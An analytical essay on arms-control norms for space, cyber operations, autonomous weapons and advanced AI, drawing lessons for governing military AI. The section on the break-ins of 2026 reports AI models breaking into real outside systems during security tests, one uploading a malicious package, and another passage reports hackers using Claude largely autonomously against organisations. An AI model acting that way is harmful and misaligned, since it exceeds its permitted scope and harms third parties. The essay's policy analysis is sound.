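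The earlier pause in testing is also a reason for caution. It lasted 21 years after 1985, four times as long as the present one, and ended when China, which had played no part in the American and Soviet restraint, tested its own anti-satellite missile. The American record since 2022 is even weaker evidence that a norm is taking hold, because the United States had already gone 14 years without a destructive test before it made its pledge.

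Restraint is more informative when a state has a reason to break the rule. Russia has had a reason to destroy foreign commercial satellites, since Ukraine's army depends on them, but it has not done so. Fear of retaliation could explain this, as could the futility of shooting one by one at networks of thousands of small satellites such as Starlink. China may soon provide a clearer case. The Secure World Foundation mentions reports that China has a new direct-ascent interceptor, which its engineers will presumably want to test. If they test it without breaking up a satellite, China will be following the norm even though this leaves it less sure that the weapon works. But China now has many satellites of its own to protect from debris, so self-interest would still be enough to explain its restraint.

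## Cyber operations: norms agreed while the attacks go on

States constantly break into other countries' computers to spy, and occasionally do so to wipe data or cut off electricity. The victim may not notice for years, whereas radar operators can tell when a state has blown up a satellite. States have also spent two decades at the United Nations negotiating which cyber operations are acceptable, and the General Assembly has endorsed the resulting norms without a vote.

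### Two decades of UN talks

Russia first raised the subject in the General Assembly in 1998. From 2004 the UN convened six successive expert groups, each with officials from 15 to 25 states who could adopt a report only by consensus. Four groups adopted reports, in 2010, 2013, 2015 and 2021.

The 2015 group had members from 20 states, including the United States, Russia, China and Israel. The United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) contains the eleven voluntary norms they agreed on. Some ask states to help one another, report software flaws or respect human rights online. The norms that matter most for attacks are these:

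- **Critical infrastructure.** A state should not carry out or knowingly support cyber activity that breaks its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure, or stops it from serving the public.
- **Emergency response teams.** A state should not harm the computers of another state's official response teams, which help victims recover from attacks, or use its own teams to attack anyone. The idea resembles the protection that Dunant won for army medics.
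- **Territory.** A state should not knowingly let anyone use its territory for cyber operations that break international law.

The infrastructure norm is weaker than it looks because it covers only activity that is already illegal. According to the report, the norms aren't meant to prohibit anything international law allows.

The next group failed in June 2017. Its American member, Michele Markoff, wanted the report to state clearly that three bodies of law apply to cyber operations: the right of self-defence, humanitarian law (which limits how armies fight) and the law on countermeasures (otherwise unlawful steps a victim may take to make an offender stop). CCDCOE's *Back to Square One?* names Russia, China and Cuba as the objectors. Some members argued that discussing these laws would send the wrong message in a report about preventing conflict. Markoff (2017), in *Explanation of Position*,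 concluded that the objectors thought their states could act in cyberspace "with no limits or constraints".

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The Year in Review* (2017) gives two accounts of the failure. In one, members had agreed on about 95% of the text before Cuba blocked it at the last minute. In the other, their views were never compatible. The dispute was over how a victim may lawfully respond, and therefore over how anyone would enforce the norms. The norms themselves did not cause the breakdown, since Markoff said members had made progress on putting them into practice.

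In 2018 the General Assembly set up two rival bodies. Russia sponsored a working group open to every UN member, and the United States sponsored a sixth expert group. Both reached consensus in 2021. The expert group settled part of the 2017 dispute by noting that humanitarian law applies to cyber operations in armed conflict and that saying so did not legitimise conflict.

A second open working group finished in July 2025. The United Nations' *Final report of the open-ended working group* (2025) reaffirms the eleven norms and records states' "serious concern" about growing attacks on critical infrastructure. It adds no norms, leaves each state to decide which of its infrastructure is critical, and carries forward an unfinished checklist of steps for following the norms. Bean, in *Rare UN Consensus and Progress on Cybersecurity*, called the agreement a significant breakthrough but thought members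 had weakened the language on implementation.

### The permanent forum in 2026

The working group's successor, the Global Mechanism, has no end date. It works in five-year cycles that finish with a review conference, and it keeps the consensus rule. Its first meeting, in March 2026, ended without agreement on an agenda or on who would lead its two subgroups, according to Digital Watch's *UN Global Mechanism on ICT security discusses procedures, debates co-facilitator appointments*. By July members had adopted agendas for 2026 and 2027. One subgroup deals with threats to critical infrastructure and the other with helping countries defend themselves. UNODA set their first meetings for 7 to 11 December 2026.

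Governments still disagree over whether legally binding agreements are needed. NAMIB's *Substantive Work of the UN Global Mechanism Has Commenced* (2026), a Russian account of the July session, stresses Russia's call for them. Other governments think the existing norms are enough and that states should start following them.

EU Cyber Direct's *The permanent turn of the UN Global Mechanism on ICT Security* expects the Mechanism to produce practical work, such as a usable directory of crisis contacts, more than new norms. It also notes that the new forum, being permanent, lacks the deadline that pushed delegates in the earlier working group to compromise. The forum is not very open to the people who run networks. Of the 92 outside organisations that applied to take part, 50 were turned away because at least one state objected to each, and the objecting states did not have to give a reason.

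### The infrastructure norm against the record

On 23 December 2015 the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers took control of systems at three Ukrainian electricity distributors and cut power to about 225,000 customers.

| Operation | Effect | Whom governments blamed | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's power grid, December 2015 and 2016 | Outages of up to six hours in 2015, and of about an hour in part of Kyiv in 2016 | Russian military intelligence | EU sanctions in July 2020 and American charges against six officers that October |
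| NotPetya, June 2017 | Data-destroying malware that spread worldwide from Ukrainian accounting software and did about $10 billion of damage, by an American estimate | Russian military intelligence | American sanctions in March 2018, then the EU sanctions and American charges of 2020 |
| Volt Typhoon, made public in May 2023 | Hidden access to American communications, energy, transport and water systems, with no known damage | China | The FBI removed malware from hundreds of hijacked routers |

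Russia and China deny responsibility, and none of the six officers has stood trial.

The attacks on Ukraine's grid are the clearest breach of the UN norm, because the hackers meant to stop a public service. Ukraine blamed Russia at once, but the EU sanctions and American charges came almost five years later. NotPetya spread far beyond Ukraine, halting port terminals run by the shipping company Maersk and disrupting American hospitals. Britain, the United States and several allies blamed Russia within eight months. In its statement, the White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised consequences, but did not mention the UN norm.

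Volt Typhoon exposes a gap in the norm's wording. American agencies said in February 2024 that the hackers had kept access to some networks for at least five years and were preparing to disrupt them in a crisis. The norm covers damaging or impairing infrastructure, and a state that only hides inside a network has done neither. The 1925 gas protocol similarly did not ban stockpiles. The United States has benefited from the gap too, if a 2019 *New York Times* report is right that American forces had placed malware in Russia's power grid. In April 2025 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Chinese officials had indirectly acknowledged the intrusions at a private meeting and linked them to American support for Taiwan. If so, China was using the intrusions as a warning, which works only if the other side believes an attack might come.

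Since its full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, Russia has also destroyed power stations with missiles and drones. These do far more damage than hacking, so a norm about cyberattacks does little to help a country whose grid is being bombed.

The territory norm was tested in 2021, when a ransomware gang that American officials said was based in Russia shut down Colonial Pipeline, which carries much of the fuel used on the American east coast. President Biden gave President Putin a list of 16 kinds of infrastructure that he said should be off limits. In January 2022, Russia arrested members of another gang at Washington's request. It invaded Ukraine the next month, and the cooperation stopped.

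Almost every state has adopted the infrastructure norm, but the states best able to break it show little restraint. No publicly known cyberattack has caused a long blackout in a country at peace. The norm could be one reason, but attackers also find it difficult to keep a grid down and have reason to fear retaliation.

### The 2015 bargain on commercial theft

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced a narrower understanding, which ruled out one motive for spying but none of the methods. They agreed that neither government would "conduct or knowingly support cyber-enabled theft of intellectual ..." to give its companies a competitive advantage. Lawfare's *What the National Counterintelligence and Security Center Really Said* explains that both governments deliberately left themselves free to steal the same information for other purposes, such as national security.

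The main measurement comes from the American security company FireEye, which tracked 72 groups it suspected of working from China or for the Chinese state. Lawfare reports that FireEye's count of networks under active attack fell from between 60 and 70 a month in 2014 to fewer than ten a month from autumn 2015, a drop of at least 83%. Reuters' *Chinese Economic Cyber-Espionage Plummets in U.S* (2016) put the fall at 90% over two years.

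The understanding can't have started the decline, which began more than a year earlier. FireEye's *Redline Drawn* (2016) suggests several causes:

- **Reform in China.** Xi was centralising the armed forces' cyber units and stopping officials from using state resources for their own ends.
- **Exposure.** In February 2013 a report traced years of corporate theft to a Chinese army unit.
- **American pressure.** In May 2014 the United States charged five Chinese officers, and in September 2015, days before Xi's visit, Obama said he was preparing measures against China.

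According to MIT Technology Review's *The Decline in Chinese Cyberattacks*, some Obama officials treated the decline as proof that their approach had worked. It began within weeks of the charges, which is consistent with their view, but the reforms could also explain the timing. FireEye saw no coordinated change across the groups, and 13 of them still broke into corporate networks in the United States, Europe and Japan after the understanding.

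FireEye's count covered only the networks it monitored or investigated, so a hacker who learned to hide better would look like one who had stopped. Many analysts think commercial theft passed from the army to China's civilian intelligence service, whose hackers were more careful.

Reuters reported in November 2018 that Rob Joyce, a senior official at the US National Security Agency, had said China was "well beyond the bounds" of the understanding, but that attacks had fallen "dramatically" since 2015. One explanation, from the Council on Foreign Relations, is that Beijing never meant to give up the theft and only wanted to stop getting caught. Another is that China lost its reason to comply when relations worsened and the trade war began.

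The understanding probably extended a decline that had already begun, and it partly held for two or three years. That is a better record of restraint than the infrastructure norm has, even though commercial theft was already widespread in 2015 and destructive attacks were rare. The understanding covered one kind of theft and involved two governments, one of which could threaten the other with sanctions.

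### Why cyber norms are hard to keep

A government that reveals a cyber weapon usually loses it, because the victim can fix the flaw it exploits. States therefore keep their tools secret, and nobody can count them as inspectors count missiles. Secrecy also hides restraint. If a state decides not to attack a power grid, other governments may never find out, so they can't follow its example or reward it.

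Attribution, or establishing who carried out an attack, is slow and usually depends on intelligence that governments don't want to publish, so an accused state can deny everything and demand proof. Chemical weapons inspectors can test soil and grenades in public laboratories, but no international body has a comparable role for cyberattacks.

A hacker who has entered a power company's network may want to copy documents, demand a ransom or cut the power, and defenders often can't tell which until it happens. Nearly every large state spies this way and wants to continue, so a norm against intrusion has little chance of taking hold. A norm against damage would still allow hackers to break in and prepare to cause it. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that in the UN's July 2026 talks, states described a growing overlap between government operations,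 criminals and politically motivated hackers, and the use of proxies that let governments deny involvement.

Most operations are also too small to provoke much reaction. A single theft or brief disruption seems a poor reason for a crisis, and over time victims come to expect such operations. Constant use can so create an unwritten norm, under which victims tolerate operations that violate the written ones.

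### Mazanec's prediction

In the summer of 2015, as the UN experts were finishing their eleven norms, the American defence analyst Brian Mazanec predicted that norms restraining cyberwarfare might never emerge. His paper, *Why International Order in Cyberspace Is Not Inevitable* (Mazanec 2015), answered two scholars who thought that the great powers would inevitably cooperate. He adapted the norm life cycle to new weapons by studying chemical and biological weapons, the bombing of cities, and nuclear weapons, and concluded that a norm emerges mainly when powerful states think it serves their interests, though several other conditions help.

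| Condition that helps a norm emerge | Mazanec's judgement of cyber weapons in 2015 |
|---|---|
| Powerful states think it serves them | No. China, Russia and the United States each seemed to expect more from using the weapons than from limiting them |
| It can build on an accepted norm | With difficulty. The best candidate was the protection of civilians in war |
| It comes before the weapon spreads | Too late. Another analyst had counted 16 major attacks from 2006 to 2013 |
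| Industry and others exaggerate the danger | Partly. Security firms gained from alarm, but experts disagreed about the threat |
| People believe there is no defence | Yes, but such norms are fragile, because states keep the weapon in order to retaliate |
| One state dominates, or the weapon spreads slowly | No. Many states could afford cyber weapons |

Mazanec also examined six large attacks between 2007 and 2013 and found that four had hit civilian targets. He attributed the attacks on banks, websites and an oil company to Russia and Iran, and those on Syrian air defences and Iranian nuclear centrifuges to Israel and the United States. He thought that American restraint might support a narrower norm against attacking civilians. But the United States was expanding its cyber forces, and Edward Snowden's leaks about American spying had damaged trust.

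Mazanec was too pessimistic about whether states would agree on norms. Within months the General Assembly had backed the experts' norms, and ten years later all UN members reaffirmed them. He was largely right about conduct, since the strongest states have kept preparing or carrying out the operations that the norms discourage. In *Bad News* he predicted that states would abide by a norm only if they saw an advantage in it. China's behaviour over commercial theft fits this prediction, because American charges and threats made stealing less advantageous.

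Mazanec's claim that the moment had passed is less convincing, because the bans on gas and landmines also came late. Landmines, which he left out of his comparison, weaken his emphasis on powerful states too, since several of those states never joined the ban. His main condition is hard to test because he inferred what states wanted partly from how they behaved, which makes the argument circular.

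### Norms as processes

Finnemore approached the subject differently in *Constructing Norms for Global Cybersecurity* (2016), written with the lawyer Duncan Hollis. They objected that diplomats treated norms as finished products and argued over the wording, as if a good text would change behaviour by itself. In their view norms grow out of repeated dealings within particular groups, so it matters who accepts a norm, in what forum, and whether others use incentives, persuasion or social pressure to spread it. A norm that engineers adopt in a trade association will develop differently from one that states adopt at the UN, even if the words are identical. They also rejected the idea that cyberspace is too unusual for experience with other norms to apply.

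This partly answers Mazanec. If norms keep developing, a lack of restraint in one year doesn't prove that a norm has failed, and a norm that starts late may still take hold. But Finnemore and Hollis allowed that failure "may even be the dominant outcome".

The UN talks have developed much as they described. The process survived the collapse of 2017, grew from 25 states to all UN members and became permanent. Governments have also begun to cite the norms when they accuse one another. The White House did not mention them when it condemned the NotPetya attack in 2018. But in July 2021, after hackers had broken into Microsoft Exchange email servers around the world, the European Union urged China to respect the UN norms and not to let attackers use its territory. In May 2025 the Czech government cited the norms when it blamed a Chinese group for hacking its foreign ministry.

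These are changes in how governments argue. Tsagourias, in *Slow Process of Normativizing Cyberspace*, compares declarations that international law applies to cyberspace to an architect's plan for a house, which can exist for years before anyone builds. Finnemore and Hollis's account is also hard to refute, because almost any result can count as a stage in a continuing process. It is most useful for comparing processes. The Obama–Xi understanding came with a threat of sanctions and was followed by fewer recorded thefts for a few years. The UN process, which has nearly two hundred members and no penalties, has produced a shared vocabulary for complaints but little visible restraint.

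## What the record implies for AI

AI has no single date of first use, so nobody can say whether a rule on "military AI" would come early or late. AI is a way of making software, and armies use it to translate documents and plan supplies as well as to guide weapons. Some military uses of AI have already killed people, while others exist only in proposals. The three stages still apply to each use separately.

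| Use of AI | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Weapons that select and attack targets, and software that suggests targets to officers | Early use: a few armies have them in combat |
| Cyber agents, which carry out a break-in step by step with little human direction | Early use, and spreading fast |
| AI in nuclear command | Before use for the decision to launch, as far as outsiders know; unclear for warning and planning |
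| Systems far more capable than today's | Before use: nobody has built them |

In November 2025 the American AI company Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and left most of the work to the model. Similar tools have since spread. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre saw "a marked rise" in such attacks from September 2026, according to CyberScoop's *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*. The Centre thought the attacks were faster and cheaper than before but not new in kind.

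Evidence on nuclear command is thin because governments keep their systems secret. David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* describes Perimeter, a system the Soviet Union built in the 1980s so that it could retaliate even if an attack had killed its leaders. A few officers in a bunker still had to decide whether to launch. In October 2024 General Anthony Cotton, who then headed American nuclear forces, said AI could help his staff handle information but must never make the decisions. Outsiders can't check how much AI is already used this way.

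### Autonomous weapons in combat

Drones dominate the war in Ukraine, but not every drone is an autonomous weapon, and many accounts do not clearly distinguish the two. Deen (2026), in *UN’s Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, lists drone strikes in Ukraine and Sudan as reasons for a treaty on autonomous weapons, but does not show that a machine chose the targets.

In 2021 a UN panel of experts reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted retreating fighters in Libya in 2020 and could attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen a target by itself or killed anyone. In 2023 the Ukrainian company Saker told journalists that its drones had made autonomous attacks on a small scale. More commonly in Ukraine, a pilot picks the target and software then steers the drone over the last stretch, where jamming often cuts the radio link.

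Software that suggests targets is already in use. In February 2024 an American official told Bloomberg that AI had helped find targets for air strikes in Iraq and Syria. That April, +972 Magazine reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers often spent about 20 seconds on each before approving a strike. The Israeli army replied that its analysts check every target independently. In both cases a person formally made the decision, so a rule on autonomous weapons would not cover them. But a 20-second check may add little human judgement.

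In August 2026, the ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* called the weapons "already a reality", while the ICRC's president and the UN Secretary-General wrote that the world was "dangerously close" to machines targeting humans, according to The Standard's *UN and Red Cross call for urgent rules on autonomous weapons*. Both can be true, since air defences already shoot down missiles without a human choosing each one. The two leaders want to keep machines from targeting people, but this may already have happened unnoticed, because wreckage rarely shows whether a person or a program picked the target.

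Trager (2022), in *The Security Governance Challenge of Emerging Technologies*, gives three reasons for urgency. Weapons that need no operators could attack in very large numbers, and a government could use them to frighten its own people. To defeat enemy machines, armies would have to make these weapons unpredictable, which would make them hard for even their own designers to predict. An attacker could also use them to kill a politician or campaigner without being identified.

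### The Geneva talks

Governments first discussed autonomous weapons in the UN Human Rights Council and took the subject to the CCW in 2013, according to a workshop report from the Red Cross and Red Crescent movement (RCRC Conference, 2022). Eight years later, a CCW review conference could agree only on ten more days of talks, according to Trager. In 2023 the UN Secretary-General and the president of the ICRC asked for a treaty by 2026, and 164 states backed an Austrian resolution on autonomous weapons at the General Assembly, according to the ICRC. In September 2026 the CCW's experts, under a Dutch chair, agreed on a text defining the weapons (AFP, *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons*, 2026). Løvold calls the experts' report heavily watered down and blames the United States and Russia.

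The review conference that followed, from 16 to 21 November, had to decide whether to open treaty negotiations. Russia objected to the European Union's right to speak and blocked the agenda. Tariq Rauf, a former official of the International Atomic Energy Agency, told Deen that delegates therefore spent the whole week in informal sessions.

Most governments wanted a binding rule, though the size of the majority depends on the question.

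- **At the conference.** By the midpoint the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one, according to Jurist. The CCW has 128 members.
- **Worldwide.** The same group counts 130 countries in favour and about a dozen against, as Edwards (2026), in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*, reports.
- **At the General Assembly.** In October 2026, 163 states voted for a resolution on autonomous weapons (Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*). That is one fewer than in 2023, and voting for a resolution commits a government to much less than a treaty does.

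Two-thirds of the world's governments, 130 countries, now want to negotiate a binding rule. That is twice the share at which Finnemore and Sikkink expect a norm to start spreading rapidly, but the norm has not spread that way among the states that build the most advanced weapons. Wanting negotiations isn't the same as adopting a norm, and many of the 130 countries would not have to give up anything they have.

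Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a protocol. The United States preferred voluntary norms. Russia said that existing humanitarian law already covers autonomous weapons, and Israel also opposed binding rules, according to The Jerusalem Post's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028*. The American and Russian positions differ in principle, but under the consensus rule either was enough to stop a treaty mandate.

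Løvold records how the mandate weakened during the week.

| When | What the draft asked for |
|---|---|
| Early in the week | Negotiations on a legally binding protocol by 2028 |
| Thursday evening | The same, but with "consider and formulate" as an alternative to "negotiate" and "instrument" as an alternative to "protocol" |
| Friday afternoon | Negotiations on a "framework protocol" that would mainly specify and codify existing law |
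| Saturday, about 2:00 | Negotiations by consensus on an instrument that would include prohibitions and restrictions |
| Saturday, 3:30 | Experts to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" |

Delegates heard that the head of the Russian delegation had no instructions from Moscow to accept negotiations of any kind. The final text gives the experts 2027 and 2028 to draft the instrument. They will then recommend whether it should be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework.

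Switzerland, whose ambassador Julien Thöni presided, called this a significant step forward. Corriere del Ticino's *Conferenza sui robot killer, per il DFAE è «Un passo avanti significativo»* (2026) reports the foreign ministry's view that the outcome showed progress was possible despite geopolitical tension, that all the main military powers had agreed the weapons need an instrument, and that the consensus rule had made a binding mandate impossible for now. The ministry also accepted that most of the work lay ahead. Stop Killer Robots saw the mandate as diluted and as a delay to prohibitions.

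The Swiss argument has some support in the history of arms control, where weak texts have sometimes helped later negotiators. But Percy and Renic's argument for repeated rounds depends on something changing between rounds, and the mandate changes neither the consensus rule nor the interests of the states that used it. If the experts fail, the majority could negotiate elsewhere, as supporters of the landmine ban did. Løvold thinks governments that are serious about the subject must now do so. Rauf thinks the outcome will depend on the next two years and on whether the majority is willing to move.

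### What Washington and Beijing have promised

The two leading AI powers have also talked directly, and the broadest of their promises exists only in speech.

| Date | Promise | Form |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024, Lima | Humans keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons | Written, in each government's own account of the meeting |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents | Announced by the United States after a summit |
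| November 2026, Shenzhen | Some "joint guardrails" are necessary | Spoken, by President Trump, without details |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | The two countries should keep AI "always under human control" | In China's account of the talks |
| November 2026, Shenzhen | Humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI | Spoken, by the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent |

Axios reports the September announcement in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and Catherine Thorbecke describes the Chinese account and Trump's remark in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that Bessent's version did not appear in any written statement released after the talks.

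The Lima sentence is narrow but clear, and both governments published it. It covers one decision but not software that warns of an attack or ranks the options a president sees, which could shape that decision without making it. The Shenzhen promises are broader and much vaguer. "Human control" may mean that a person approves each strike or only that someone could switch the system off, and taking part in a decision is weaker than controlling it.

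If Bessent's account is right, the United States accepted a limit on all military AI in conversation with China in the same month that it opposed binding talks in Geneva. The positions are compatible, since an unwritten understanding with one rival isn't binding. But a third country can't hold either government to a limit that neither has published. The 2015 understanding on commercial hacking, which was also not a treaty, at least named the forbidden conduct and came with a threat of sanctions.

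### What the three views advise

The three views disagree less over AI than their supporters might expect, because each has its best advice for a different use.

| Use | If rules must come before use | If norms follow visible harm | If the weapon decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous weapons and targeting aids | Limit now what armies don't yet rely on, such as swarms that hunt people, and treat a weak text as a first draft | Document the deaths, make each army explain why it needs the weapon, and leave the CCW if it produces nothing | Give up on a general ban and limit versions that endanger their own users or that armed groups could buy |
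| Cyber agents | Concentrate on attacks that cut off power or water, since spying is too common to stop | Seek rules straight after a serious attack | Expect states to keep the tools, and bargain over one kind of harm |
| Nuclear command | Turn the Lima sentence into a binding rule before anyone automates a launch | Use near-misses as evidence, because nobody can afford to learn from a launch | Expect success on the launch decision, which leaders want to keep, and resistance on warning systems |
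| Far more capable systems | Agree on broad terms now and revise them often | Build support from smaller accidents | Expect little unless leading states fear the system itself or doubt they will win |

Autonomous weapons most resemble bombing from the air. Aircraft also shared technology with civilian industry and improved quickly, and the leading air powers found them too useful to give up. Armies had largely stopped valuing landmines by 1997, which makes mines a weaker comparison, though campaigners prefer it because a mine also strikes without a human choosing the victim. Trager similarly argues that checking compliance mattered less for chemical and biological weapons because some powerful countries thought them less effective than the alternatives. Armies expect autonomous weapons, however, to become more useful.

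The comparison with bombing fails because people on the ground know when a city has been bombed, but they can't see whether a drone's pilot or its software chose the target. An army could add or remove that software overnight. Software also spreads by copying, whereas a bomber force takes years to build. Trager still sees a chance to control the hardware, because large swarms may need a major state's resources. He suggests something like the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which a few states could hold the most advanced systems, would have reason to keep others from getting them, and would offer security guarantees to states that went without them.

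That proposal accounts for the interests of powerful states, but it depends on a resource being scarce. Non-proliferation inspectors can track uranium and plutonium, but a small armed drone contains no equivalent material. Trager concedes that simple uses of AI in drones may be impossible to contain. The states left outside would also have to accept permanent inferiority in a weapon that, unlike the atomic bomb, armies expect to use routinely.

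**Cyber agents** are closest to the hacking that the 2015 understanding covered. A government could order its own units to stop stealing company secrets, at least for a time. It has less control over agents, because criminals can build them on commercial or downloaded models. A downloaded copy can't be recalled, and whoever runs it may have no connection to a state. One advantage of the existing UN norm on critical infrastructure is that it prohibits a harm rather than a tool, so it covers a state's attack on a power grid whether a person or an agent carries it out.

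A ban on **AI in nuclear command** would resemble the ban on blinding lasers, because it would forbid one act that leaders have little wish to perform and leave related uses alone. It would be harder to verify, since no manufacturer will advertise a launch system at an arms fair. Governments guard their command systems more closely than almost anything else, and neither the United States nor China is likely to let the other examine its code. A state could also comply technically while its officers, with only minutes to decide, approved whatever the machine advised. The Soviet biological weapons programme shows how long a secret breach can last without inspection. The main safeguard is that a ruler has a strong reason of his own to keep the decision, though the Soviet Perimeter system suggests that fear of a surprise attack can weaken that reason.

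**AI systems far more capable than today's** have no good precedent. The nearest is the 1977 treaty on environmental modification, in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up a technology whose power neither could predict. But weather weapons belonged to a few government programmes and had no commercial market. Companies build advanced AI to sell, and making it more capable also makes it a better product. The same model can help a doctor or a hacker, so a rule would restrict a large civilian industry as well as armies. AI is also advancing so fast that an exact description of a dangerous system might go out of date while delegates were still discussing it.

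### The break-ins of 2026

People who think norms follow harm could point to a possible shock in 2026. Between July and September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real outside systems during security tests. The company described them in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* and The Indian Express' *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* later reported similar incidents.

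Three responses followed.

- **Companies changed their own practice.** In October Anthropic reported, in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, that it had suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.
- **Regulators turned to existing law.** On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the European Commission planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI, which had disclosed similar incidents, as soon as that month.
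- **The United States and China set up contact.** The channel for AI incidents dates from September, soon after the first disclosures, but nothing public shows that the break-ins led to it.

None of these is a new binding rule between states, and the November conference on autonomous weapons ended weakly despite the publicity. The incidents lacked much of what made landmines shocking, since the companies disclosed them, nobody was maimed, and there was no enemy to blame. Computer logs are also poor material for a campaign. Campaigners would have had to persuade governments that accidents in a company's tests were related to the weapons under discussion in Geneva, which armies fire on purpose.

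The European response is better evidence for early rules. The Commission could prepare investigations within months because the EU had already passed its AI Act, which since August 2026 has let the Commission evaluate general-purpose models and fine their makers. But the act may not apply to this case. The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* notes that some lawyers think the act's research exemption covers such tests. The 1899 ban on gas shells left a comparable gap because it did not cover gas cylinders.

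Only a few months have passed, while the landmine campaign took years. A break-in that shut a hospital, or one that a rival government mistook for an attack, would be a harder test of whether such shocks lead to rules.

### Agreeing before superintelligence exists

In Canfil's account of early arms control, secrecy keeps a leader from seeing how close its rivals are. He suggests that this account may offer insights into the race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that would outperform the best humans at nearly every mental task.

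The account fits AI only partly. Companies sell access to their models and publish test scores, so each government can compare the other's released systems with its own far more easily than Washington could compare Soviet rainmaking with its own. But companies hide their training methods and models in development, and armies hide how they use the models. A government can therefore know its lead in released systems but misjudge its lead in the next generation, which matters more when it decides whether to accept a limit. In that case, Canfil's model would predict that the leader refuses a limit until a rival has nearly caught up.

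AI also differs from weather weapons in that some researchers expect a superintelligence to endanger whoever builds it. In the invented example that illustrated Canfil's argument, a leader confident of staying ahead expected to gain 6 points by competing, while a ban was worth zero. If there is also a probability *r* that the race ends in a disaster in which every state loses 100 points, competing is worth 6(1 − *r*) − 100*r*, which falls below zero once *r* exceeds about 6%.

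Even a leader sure of its lead would then prefer a ban. But a ban is worth less if the rival might cheat. Suppose the leader sees a 30% chance that its rival would secretly build the system anyway and win, in which case the leader would lose 10 points and face the same risk of disaster. The leader then prefers the ban only if *r* is above about 11%. Better verification would lower that threshold, and better evidence about the danger would help governments judge whether *r* is above it. But nobody can measure *r*, and a government that wants to race can always choose a low estimate.

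The history of the atomic bomb suggests that a shared danger may not be enough to bring about agreement. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with the bomb, offered through the Baruch Plan to put the technology under international control. Trager recalls that the Soviet Union would not accept the plan's strict monitoring and sanctions. It also objected to being inspected before the Americans had given up their weapons. The country that was ahead proposed the limit and the country that was behind refused it, so a far-sighted leader is not enough either. The two sides agreed on nuclear tests and the spread of the bomb only in the 1960s, when both were heavily armed.

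Several groups have nonetheless proposed agreements on advanced AI before it exists. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, an American campaign group, published a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely. A month earlier, another group of scientists and former leaders asked governments to agree on "red lines" for AI by the end of 2026. The two leading powers have come closest to such an agreement in the Shenzhen talks, which left the guardrails unspecified.

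Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who expect superintelligence to be catastrophic, went further and drafted a treaty. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) would have the United States and China lead a coalition that limits how much computing anyone may use to train a model and tracks specialised AI chips. Inspectors can count chips more easily than copies of software, because few factories can make the chips and using them in bulk takes large, power-hungry buildings.

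Engineers keep finding ways to get more from the same amount of computing, so a precise computing limit that is safe one year may be too high the next. The Future of Life Institute's wording would last longer because it names the thing to be prevented, but it gives inspectors nothing to measure. A treaty modeled on the Chemical Weapons Convention could use both, with a general prohibition in the treaty and computing limits in an annex that members can revise quickly.

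Someone would also have to do the revising, and Trager wants standing international bodies that can prepare rules as technologies emerge, so that governments don't have to start from nothing each time. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) argues that leading AI companies can now change global security faster than governments can write regulations, and that their decisions about whether and how to release a model can affect the risk from weapons of mass destruction. Trager's bodies would have to close that gap. Negotiators of earlier arms treaties could assume that a government that signed would control its own arsenal, but a treaty on superintelligence would depend on governments knowing what companies are building and being able to stop them.
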